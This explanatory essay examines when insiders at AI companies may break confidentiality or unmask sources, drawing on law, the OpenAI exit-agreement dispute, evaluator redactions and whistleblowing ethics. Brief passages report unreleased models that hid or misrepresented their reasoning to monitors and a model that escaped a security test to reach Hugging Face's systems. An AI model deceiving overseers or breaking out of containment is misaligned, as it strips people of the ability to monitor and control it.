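# When insiders at AI organisations may break confidentiality or identify anonymous sources

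## Who counts as an insider, and what disclosure and unmasking mean

An insider at an AI organisation is an employee, contractor, outside evaluator or board member with access to information that the organisation has not made public. Most insiders have promised to keep that information confidential, usually in a contract called a non-disclosure agreement. An insider breaches confidentiality by revealing non-public information to someone the organisation has not authorised to receive it. Whistleblowing is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, and does not always involve a breach. Unmasking means working out or revealing who an anonymous source is without that person's consent, and its victim is the source rather than the organisation.

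These ideas are much older than the AI industry, and lawmakers shaped them around fraud, unsafe products and corrupt officials. They fit AI awkwardly because a handful of companies hold most of the evidence about the most capable systems, and because conduct that worries an insider may be legal.

### Who the insiders are and what they know

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the main European statute on whistleblowers, covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors (including non-executive ones), volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors or suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned something during recruitment. But it protects them only when they report breaches of Union law in certain fields, such as product safety, so it is more useful for deciding who counts as an insider than for deciding which dangers an insider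 may reveal.

Employees see the most. A researcher at an AI company can read the raw output of unreleased models, test results that are never published, and colleagues' arguments about whether to go ahead. A contractor usually sees only part of the work, perhaps just the transcripts the company pays her to grade. Outside evaluators are independent bodies, such as METR, that are given access by a company to test its models or investigate incidents. They see a model's behaviour at first hand, but on terms the company has set. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that the public needs to know those terms: how long and how deep the access was, whether the company paid, and what the evaluator was free to disclose.

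Board members know about budgets, release decisions and quarrels among executives, but mostly depend on management for the technical facts. A board member may know that a launch went ahead despite an objection without being able to judge whether the objection was sound. The person who raised it may never learn that the board discussed it.

### Why outsiders cannot learn the same things

Once a company sells a product, users complain about it, academics test it and competitors analyse it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only inside the company gets no such outside scrutiny, and most regulatory duties begin only at release. Such models may still do important work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure among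 their tasks, and finds no standard procedure for reporting on these models.

Companies have published little even about the models they release. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. The figures are two years old, and a low score is evidence that a developer disclosed little, not that its models are dangerous. But this lack of disclosure means that an outsider who wants to know whether a safety measure works has to ask someone who has seen it tested.

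Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from about 2019, observes that trade secrecy makes proprietary algorithms hard to examine, whether through legal discovery or public scrutiny. She concludes that whistleblowers have to fill part of the gap left by regulation. Her example is Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements to describe the harvesting of about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. European Union lawmakers reasoned similarly about ordinary goods. A recital to their directive describes the businesses that make and distribute products as the primary source of evidence about whether those products are safe.

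Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for a November 2026 news report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, which researchers found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for human monitors. Readers cannot check the tests behind these statements. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed on the record that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, but neither company published the results the sources described.

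*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, concluded that insiders are "among the few people who can hold [these companies] accountable to the public". The signatories had a stake in this conclusion because they were asking for protection, but their description of the gap matches what the researchers on internal deployment found two years later.

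### Five ways of passing information on

People often use "leak" for any disclosure that embarrasses a company. The word covers at least five acts, which differ in who receives the information and whether the organisation agreed.

Insiders usually share confidential information with authorisation. For example, an engineer who sends an unreleased model's test results to an outside evaluator does not breach confidentiality if a contract allows the sharing.

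An internal report stays inside the organisation, as when a contractor tells the company's safety office that a filter meant to catch requests for malicious software has been off for a week. This usually doesn't breach confidentiality either, although a company that keeps its projects separate may forbid staff to discuss one project with colleagues on another.

A report to government is a disclosure to a public authority, such as when a security engineer tells a regulator that her employer concealed the theft of a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained system). The company did not agree to this, so she appears to be in breach of her contract. But the law may override the contract by making her report a protected disclosure, for which her employer cannot legally punish her. The European Union's directive goes further and treats her as not having broken any restriction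 on disclosure, provided she had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, usually the press, whatever its purpose. A product manager who texts a reporter the launch date of a new model because he enjoys having inside information has leaked. A colleague who sends the same reporter a memo in which executives overrule the safety team has also leaked, but she is blowing the whistle too. American journalists argue about these labels. In *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing*, Veeneman reports the view of the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers, that a leaker is an anonymous source of unauthorised information, while a whistleblower releases information that shows serious wrongdoing or abuse of trust. Dana Gold, of the same group, objects that calling whistleblowers leakers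 strips them of their moral standing. Her objection to the tone is fair, but the two categories overlap. Mark Felt, the senior FBI official who secretly guided the Washington Post through Watergate, belongs in both. It is clearer to use "leak" for the route a disclosure takes and "whistleblowing" for its purpose.

The fifth act is a public warning that reveals nothing confidential. For example, a former researcher might write a newspaper column arguing that competition makes companies rush their safety tests, and cite only published documents. The letter by Hilton and colleagues is a real example, since it contains no test results or internal memos. Such a warning complies with a non-disclosure agreement, but it can still violate a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising the organisation even with public facts. The letter's signatories asked companies to give up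 such terms for criticism about risk. The weakness of this kind of warning is that readers get the insider's opinion without the evidence behind it.

European law lets people report to their employer or directly to an authority, but it protects those who go public only if they meet extra conditions. This is a form of graduated disclosure, the rule that telling a wider audience needs a stronger justification.

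### An invented case: the tester

Suppose a company releases a model together with a public safety document. According to the document, staff made 1,000 requests for help with dangerous biology, and the model gave useful help in 2% of them. Some weeks later, a tester at the company finds in the old logs that 400 of the 1,000 runs had timed out and that the scoring program had counted them all as refusals. She runs those 400 requests again, and the model gives useful help in 160 of them. With the original 20, that makes 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, which is nine times the figure the company published.

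The customer product has an additional filter that may block some of these answers. She does not know whether anyone senior knew about the fault before publication. Six people, including her, have access to the logs. She has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and a correction would delay the company's next launch.

She could tell her manager, a regulator or a reporter. She could also publish a general note on how timed-out runs distort safety scores, which would reveal nothing confidential but probably wouldn't get the 2% figure corrected. If all six find the error and five judge that publishing the logs would do more harm than good, the sixth can still publish them. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it tends to happen too often.

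### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential sources

Suppose the tester contacts a reporter. She is an anonymous source if the audience does not know her name, whether or not the reporter does. If the reporter knows it and has promised to withhold it, she is a confidential source. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* likewise defines confidential reporting as people giving their name on condition that nobody reveals it without their consent. A pseudonymous source uses an invented name, which lets readers link the source's messages and ask the source questions. For example, two people who accused the nonprofit Nonlinear in 2023 appeared in print as "Alice" and "Chloe".

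The differences matter because each arrangement fails differently. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, stress that a confidential source's name exists somewhere, if only in one person's memory, so the source depends on that person's honesty and care. A pseudonym is still an identifier, and anyone with the right background knowledge can trace it to its owner. Even full anonymity is a matter of degree. In the technical definition they adopt, a person is anonymous when others cannot pick her out from a particular group, the "anonymity set". For each of the four signatories of the 2024 letter listed only as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI", that set is the company's whole staff, while the tester's set is six people.

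Better software will not help her much, because Tor, a network that relays encrypted messages through several computers, can conceal where a message came from but not that only six people could have written it. Berendt and Schiffner think perhaps the largest problem for anonymous reporting is that the content itself identifies the author. Earlier complaints narrow the field further. More than 95% of whistleblowers try to solve the problem internally first, according to Gold's *Anonymity*, which draws on an American survey of workplaces in general, so management often already knows who was worried. If the tester emailed her manager last month about the 400 runs, her anonymity set has one member. She could protect herself by being vague, but a vague report is harder to investigate.

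### Exposing an organisation and exposing a person

When the tester gives the logs to the reporter, she reveals company information and breaks her promise to the company. If the reporter then names her, he reveals her identity and breaks his promise to her, which only she could have released him from. Either act can happen without the other. The leaked logs don't identify anyone, and a colleague who guesses that she was the source and posts her name online unmasks her without revealing any company secrets or breaking a promise to her. The company also unmasks her if it searches its access records and rules out everyone else.

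For this reason, a rule about one act does not settle the other. Someone may believe that a serious public danger overrides a company's claim to secrecy without believing that the source may be named, because the public seldom learns more about the danger from her name. A strict duty to protect sources also does not imply that company secrets deserve the same protection. The European Union's directive treats the two acts separately. One article frees people from liability for the information they properly report. Another forbids recipients of a report to reveal the reporting person's identity, or anything from which others could deduce it, without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires this for an investigation or a court case.

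One could reasonably challenge this separation, because if the tester may break her promise to prevent a grave harm, perhaps the reporter may sometimes break his for the same reason. But he would need to show what harm naming her would prevent, and the wrong safety figure doesn't show that.

### The interests in play

Public safety is the interest on the tester's side, since regulators, customers and other researchers may be relying on the 2% figure. The competing interests are the company's trade secrets and security. The logs may show rivals how the company tests and trains its models. The 160 successful requests amount to instructions for getting dangerous help, which makes them an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread can cause or enable harm.

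These conflicts are often less severe than they seem. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can publish general facts about risks without weakening security, that they should handle specific vulnerabilities carefully and give advance notice to those who can fix them, and that they can share commercially sensitive material with a government able to keep it safe. On that reasoning, the corrected 18% could be public while the requests stay secret. But Bommasani and colleagues were writing about disclosure that companies plan in advance, and an insider copying files in a hurry is less able to separate the harmless parts from the harmful ones.

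Colleagues also have an interest in confidentiality, because people admit doubts and mistakes more readily when they do not expect to read about them in the news. OpenAI appealed to a similar concern in autumn 2026, when it said it had parted with three researchers for "breaking the trust essential to our work", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

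Retaliation is harm done to someone because they made a report, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, and it puts the source's livelihood at risk. The European directive's examples include bad references, psychiatric referrals and industry-wide blacklisting. Blacklisting would be especially harmful in AI because the field has so few leading employers.

The last group is the people the report accuses, in this case whoever wrote the scoring program and whoever approved the document. The directive protects their presumption of innocence and their right to be heard, and requires authorities to protect their identity during an investigation. People have long disputed whether the accused may also know who accused them. In *Anonymity and whistleblowing*, Elliston (1982) asked whether employees can be justified in exposing others while concealing themselves. In a passage quoted by Berendt and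 Schiffner, he grants that people have a right to protect themselves against false accusations, but holds that a proper investigation with widely published results secures this right without naming the whistleblower. That works in the tester's case, because anyone with the logs can recount the 400 runs. It works much less well when the only evidence is one person's memory of a conversation, because the accused can hardly respond without learning who claims to have heard it.

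## How far a promise of secrecy binds

The tester who found a rate of 18% where her company had published 2% signed a non-disclosure agreement when she joined. The case for keeping quiet about the logs rests on that signature, and it has three premises:

1. She promised to keep the company's information confidential.
2. A promise binds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than keeping it.
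3. Nothing has cancelled this promise.

If all three are true, she should not show the logs to anyone the company hasn't authorised, unless silence would do much more harm than breaking her word, as it might in an emergency. Her own estimate that disclosure would do slightly more good than harm is not enough to justify it.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross defended the second premise in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought that one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking it. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, has to count some results that Ross's sum leaves out before she decides whether breaking the promise does more good. The company let the tester see the logs because she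 had promised not to pass them on. If testers reveal whatever they judge slightly better in the open, companies will show logs to fewer people, and the next error may go unnoticed. The tester also can't reliably judge a narrow margin, since she doesn't know what a rival could learn from the logs or how much the customer product's extra filter blocks. A consequentialist can therefore give the promise considerable weight too, though for different reasons from Ross's, and like him she will accept breaking it when the stakes are high enough.

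### Signing under financial pressure

Most people sign a non-disclosure agreement to get a job, and the agreement can bind even those who felt they had no choice because they had rent to pay. If needing a salary were enough to void a promise, hardly any employee's promise to an employer would count. Senior AI researchers also have better alternatives than almost any other workers. A contractor who grades transcripts by the hour has a stronger case that she had no choice, although she usually knows fewer secrets.

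An employer who makes secrecy a condition of a new job is offering the applicant something she did not have. But it is a threat to tell a departing employee that she will lose pay she has already earned unless she makes a new promise of secrecy. OpenAI's exit agreements came close to such a threat.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested (became theirs) over several years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause or risk losing equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million and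 credits media coverage with making the company back down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the clauses from its standard exit papers. Ordinary confidentiality duties stayed in place, so a former researcher released from a non-disparagement clause could call the company reckless but could not publish its test results.

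Thomas Hobbes would probably have said that the people who had signed owed OpenAI their silence until it released them. He held in *Leviathan* that a man who promises a thief money to save his life must pay, unless the civil law excuses him. Few philosophers now agree, because it seems strange that someone could acquire a right by making a wrongful threat. OpenAI's best defence was that it had never carried out its threat, but a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. The threat does not invalidate promises made before it, though. Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise by refusing the exit agreement, but his refusal did not cancel any confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

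### Dangers the signer could not foresee

A typical non-disclosure agreement covers all non-public information, including what the company learns years after the employee signs. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2021 could hardly have foreseen the 2026 incident that Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which one of the company's models broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It seems odd that an agreement she signed in 2021 should determine whether she may warn anyone about the early signs of such an event.

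The company can reply that the agreement is meant to cover the unforeseen. It could not list its future secrets, and the signer knew she was agreeing to keep things she had not yet heard. This is a good reply for most secrets, such as an unexpected new product or training method.

It works less well for the tester. If her contract had said "You will not tell a regulator if our published safety figure is nine times too low," most applicants would have refused to sign, and few companies would dare to include that clause. It is hard to see how signing a more general clause could count as consent to the same thing. Asking what someone would have refused to sign is easy to abuse, because anyone who regrets a promise can think of such a clause. A partial safeguard is to ask what her colleagues would have refused. They would presumably have agreed to keep secret the 160 dangerous answers and anything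 in the logs about how the company trains its models. On this reasoning, her promise still covers those, but it covers the false figure only weakly.

### People who never agreed to the secret

Customers who rely on the 2% figure made no agreement with anybody. If they have a claim to a warning, the company and the tester cannot cancel it by signing a contract with each other.

But nearly every secret disadvantages some outsider. Job applicants would like to know what a company pays its staff, and investors would like to see its rivals' plans. Lawyers keep quiet about facts that would help the other side win, and most people accept that they should. So a disadvantage to outsiders can't be enough to void a promise. But the comparison with lawyers also helps the tester, because the American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain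 death or substantial bodily harm. Lawyers debated that exception in public for decades, and clients can read it before they hire anyone. A company drafts its own non-disclosure agreement and need not include any exception for danger beyond those the law requires.

In her book *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok took a middle position that fits these cases. She thought a pledge of silence changes how a person should deliberate, because someone who has given one no longer weighs the considerations from scratch. But she also thought it matters whether the person was right to give the pledge. It is probably wrong to promise to hide a serious danger from the people exposed to it.

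### What the law enforces

A court and a philosopher may disagree about whether a promise of secrecy binds, and the insider has to plan for both views. If she breaks a non-disclosure agreement, the company can sue her for damages or ask a judge to order her to stop. American courts can refuse to enforce a term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, as with a contract to conceal a crime. But she finds out whether her case qualifies only after she has spoken and hired a lawyer.

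Non-disparagement clauses restrict more speech than defamation law does, because truth is a defence to a defamation claim but not to a claim that someone broke a contract not to criticise.

Trade secret law applies even to people who signed nothing. Under the federal statute, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A model's weights easily qualify, but a memo in which executives mock the safety team probably doesn't, even if the company wants to keep it secret. Because owners must take reasonable measures, companies also have a legal reason to ask everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement, even when they don't expect trouble.

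The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 exempts people from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The exemption also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, and an employer that leaves it out cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor under the Act.

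This exception gives the tester real but narrow protection. She could take the logs to a lawyer and ask whether the 2% figure unlawfully deceives customers. If the lawyer suspects that it does, she could send the logs to a regulator in confidence. She could not rely on the exception to give them to a reporter or to METR, and it would not help her if the danger involved no breach of the law. It lifts liability only under trade secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of contract. It also does not protect someone who broke into files she had no right to open.

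In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, adopted Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on the wording of a contract alone. In 2015 the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form that it gave to witnesses in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. The rule also covers private companies, and in 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over its separation agreements.

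In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent the SEC a complaint based on this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards, required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made no exception for reports of securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The complaint was about the contracts' wording, so it did not depend on whether OpenAI had ever enforced them.

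Rule 21F-17 helps insiders report AI dangers only when those dangers involve deceiving investors. An engineer could use it if her company told investors that a model had passed a safety test that it had failed. If the company told investors nothing about the test, she would probably have no securities violation to report.

### When the company breaks its own word

In contract law, a serious breach by one side can free the other, but only from duties under the same contract. Some insiders may feel that a company that breaks its promises to the public can no longer hold them to secrecy, but those promises are separate from the insiders' own promises to the company. The company can fairly answer that they never made their silence conditional on its good behaviour.

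The objection is stronger if the pledge was part of why she signed. Suppose recruiters told her that the company always corrects its published safety results, and she agreed to secrecy on that understanding. If managers then learn of the error and leave the 2% figure up, they have undermined the terms on which she agreed. Even then, this gives her a reason to speak about the false figure, but it doesn't entitle her to reveal the design of the next model.

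It is often hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One of the sources said that the parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

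Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that firms new to its models need its approval for their reports at first. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said it usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts were large.

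These sources were anonymous, and they described bargaining positions, which companies often abandon. The terms evaluators ended up working under are better evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

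METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, saying that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

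Anthropic can say that it kept its commitment because METR's main conclusions came out, but a critic can reply that a conclusion without its evidence is only part of a finding. This is difficult to settle because what companies consider crucial intellectual property is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, as another person with knowledge of such dealings told Reuters. An evaluator who thought the redactions excessive would still have a weaker excuse for leaking than the tester has, because METR knew about the redaction rights when it published and kept a way to tell readers that something was missing. But evaluators have less bargaining power than companies, which can give access to somebody else.

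### Secrets without a contract

People learn much of what they know about AI organisations in conversation, without a contract, so it may be unclear whether anyone promised anything. "Keep this between us" can mean that the listener must never reveal even that a secret exists, that she shouldn't let it get back to one particular person, or that she should wait three months until the announcement. Two friends can therefore sincerely agree to different things. People also say yes out of politeness, without knowing how often they let things slip, and the speaker rarely asks. Before sharing a secret that matters, the two of them should agree on who may know it and how long to keep it.

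METR treats keeping secrets as a skill to be learned. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. Researchers refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both people know which company is involved, and the organisation logs slips and near-misses. Its policy warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, since a listener can then work out by elimination what they do have. It also tells them not to base comments about AI companies on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a given capability. This protects the companies that give METR access, but it also means the public seldom hears the general impressions of some very well-informed people.

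A dispute on the forum LessWrong in November 2025 was about whether a request for secrecy binds someone who already has the information. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum. Samin (2025) wrote in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* that he had told Habryka about a third party's plans, hoping that the two would coordinate. Immediately afterwards he sent a message asking Habryka not to act on the information for any other purpose. Habryka answered a week later, beginning "lol, no". He had already told some people, and he felt free to share the information because he had agreed to nothing beforehand, though he would not make it public.

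Samin agreed that people should be able to expose wrongdoing. But these plans were not wrongdoing, and disclosure alone could damage them. He thought a trustworthy person makes sure that no one, even an opponent, ends up worse off for having dealt with him. One commenter, Joern Stoehler, said the episode made him slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka. He thought people would speak more freely under a more flexible policy, because they could easily repair a careless disclosure.

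Habryka objected that Samin had misdescribed both the request and his policy. As he understood it, Samin had asked him never to use the information against the third party, which goes far beyond confidentiality. He said that he usually honours a later request to treat something as sensitive, and will promise secrecy afterwards if he would have promised it beforehand. If he would have refused, he wants something in return for the burden, or he offers a weaker promise, such as discussing the matter with his team but not posting it online. Otherwise people could impose obligations on him by talking first and asking later. Another commenter, Simon Lermen, said that a secret can burden the person who hears it by forcing them to act, conceal or lie. Ben Pace, a colleague of Habryka's, added that Habryka keeps many secrets, including some that nobody explicitly asked him to keep.

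Habryka is right that a late request cannot create a promise by itself, because only the listener can make the promise, and he hadn't. The wording Samin quoted also supports Habryka's reading, because it asked him not to act on the information, which is more than asking him not to repeat it. But even without a promise, a listener who knows that repeating something will hurt people needs some reason to repeat it, as he would for any other harmful act. In many settings, the promise also exists before anyone asks for it. If the tester tells a close friend about the 400 timed-out runs and texts an hour later to say "please keep that quiet", she is probably reminding the friend of an understanding they already had, whereas if she sent the same text to a stranger she had told at a conference, she would be asking for a favour.

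OpenAI's exit agreements were also late requests for secrecy. The company asked departing employees for a new promise of silence after they had learned whatever they knew, under whatever terms they had accepted on joining. By Habryka's standard, the employees could have refused or asked for something in return. OpenAI offered them equity they had already earned.

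## Moral conditions for breaking confidentiality

Even if the tester's promise covers the false 2% figure only weakly, it gives her some reason to keep quiet. Much philosophical writing on whistleblowing starts from a similar idea. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, explains that people often see whistleblowing as a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that something counts against it even when it is right overall. An insider who wants to speak therefore needs a reason strong enough to outweigh her promise. Having such a reason permits her to speak but doesn't necessarily require her to. Similarly, people may give a kidney to a stranger, but hardly anyone thinks they have a duty to.

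### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business ethics, developed the best-known account of when breaking confidentiality is justified in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto. The Pinto's fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision, and Ford's engineers knew this. De George thought they had a duty to report the danger to their managers, but no duty to go to the public when the managers kept selling the car, because it would be unreasonable to expect engineers to risk their jobs over every safety dispute they lost.

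Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the "rule of thumb" that De George proposed. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns; and
3. her immediate superiors have not dealt with them, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public if two further conditions hold:

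4. she has documents that would "convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George separates permission to go public from a duty to do so because they have different harms to justify. Going public hurts the company, and colleagues who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs, so only a serious danger justifies it. Reporting the danger internally first gives the people who can fix the product fastest a chance to do so, and may make a public fight unnecessary. An employee who has done this has treated the company fairly and may speak. But a duty to speak would also oblige her to risk her career, and De George doesn't think she must do that unless she has documents and a realistic prospect of success. Otherwise, she would probably lose her job while the product stayed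 on sale.

It is odd that he requires documented evidence for a duty to go public but not for permission to do so. A false alarm can ruin a good product, so an unhelpful board does not seem to be enough to permit an insider to go public on a hunch.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students, gives a less demanding version of the list. An insider may skip some internal routes if trying them all would put her or others at unreasonable risk. She also needs only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable downsides.

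### Bok on dissent, loyalty and accusation

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation. She compares them to a player who is neither referee nor coach but tries to stop the game when his own team is at fault. In her analysis, whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and each places a different demand on the whistleblower.

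The whistleblower is a dissenter who publicly disagrees with people in authority and claims to speak for the public good. She therefore has to get her facts right and ask whether speaking out would benefit the public. The tester has started checking her facts by rerunning the 400 timed-out requests, but she should also check that the fault in the scoring program explains the whole gap.

Bok thinks insiders should take a concern outside their organisation only as a last resort, because they are turning against people who trusted them. But she doesn't require them to try every internal route first. They may skip internal routes if those routes don't fit the problem, if there is no time, or if the organisation is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence them.

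Accusers have to be fair to the people they blame. The tester can prove that the 2% figure is wrong, but she can't prove that anyone falsified it, since a programmer could easily have counted timed-out runs as refusals by mistake. If she alleges fraud, she may wrong whoever wrote the program. Bok also thinks that accusers should examine their own motives and consider giving their names, although that would be risky for the tester, who is one of only six people with access to the logs.

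The philosopher Ronald Duska rejects the part about loyalty. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he argues that nobody can owe loyalty to a company, so whistleblowing involves no real moral conflict. He may be right about companies, which exist to make money and will lay off loyal staff when it suits them. But the tester has colleagues who spoke freely in front of her, and she has made a promise, which binds her whether or not she feels loyal.

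### Davis on complicity

Michael Davis, an American philosopher who writes about engineering ethics, called De George's view the "standard theory" and argued in 1996 that it doesn't fit what real whistleblowers do. The duty in the standard theory rests on the idea that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. But whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal, so by this reasoning few of them had a duty to speak. Davis called this the paradox of burden. His paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers reveal wrongs, such as cheating on a contract, that don't threaten to injure anyone. His paradox of failure is that whistleblowers so rarely prevent the harm they warn about that an insider will seldom have strong evidence that she can.

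Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly and his colleagues argued in January 1986 against launching Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened before the launch, contradicting his employer's account. His testimony could not save the crew, but many people think he was right to give it, and Davis wanted a theory that explained why.

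Davis's answer was that the duty comes from the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, he observes that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", and he derives their obligation from complicity rather than from an ability to prevent harm. On this account, an insider must reveal what she has learned through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily if she believes that:

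- the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing; and
- her work will contribute to that wrongdoing unless she speaks publicly.

Both beliefs must be true, and she must have good grounds for them. She doesn't need to show that anyone will be injured or that speaking will work. Davis can also explain why she has the duty even when she would lose a lot by fulfilling it. An accountant must refuse to forge her company's books even if she loses her job, but few people would say she must give up her job to stop a forgery at another firm.

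A defender of De George can reply that Boisjoly's testimony did help prevent harm. NASA intended to fly the shuttle again, and later crews would be safer if investigators understood why managers had ignored the engineers. De George also wrote his conditions for cases involving dangerous products, so it is a weak objection that they don't cover contract fraud.

Davis's account has a gap too, because it gives no duty to insiders who aren't complicit. Suppose someone who works on the company's image generator finds the tester's logs in a shared folder. She had no part in the safety tests, so she has no duty under Davis's theory, even if she is the only person willing to act. Complicity also comes in degrees. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, which criticises a related theory, argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist a wrong,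 so their responsibility should differ too. A contractor who graded 30 of the 1,000 answers contributed to the 2% figure, but much less than the manager who approved it.

### Whistleblowing as part of the job

De George and Davis both have in mind a lone employee who breaks with her organisation. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), the political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola accept that such individual dissent can be praiseworthy, but they don't think it is a duty. They argue that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organisation's ordinary practices for holding itself to account.

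Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022) argue in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* that an institution is a system of connected roles, each with powers given to its holder for a purpose. The institution can do its work only if everyone uses those powers as intended, so each role-holder has a duty to do so, which the article calls "office accountability". On their account, when someone fails in this duty, the others acquire a further duty to make that person answer for it and to get the failure corrected, but only if they happen to be in a position to learn of it. This further duty is pro tanto, meaning that a stronger reason, such as a danger to someone's life, can override it.

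Their example is a scholar who suspects another of plagiarism. She may demand an explanation because both of them belong to an academic culture that works only if people don't plagiarise. She doesn't have to cite a code of conduct that her colleague signed. Similarly, the tester and her colleagues depend on one another to report faults in each other's figures. She has this duty whether or not she worked on the original tests.

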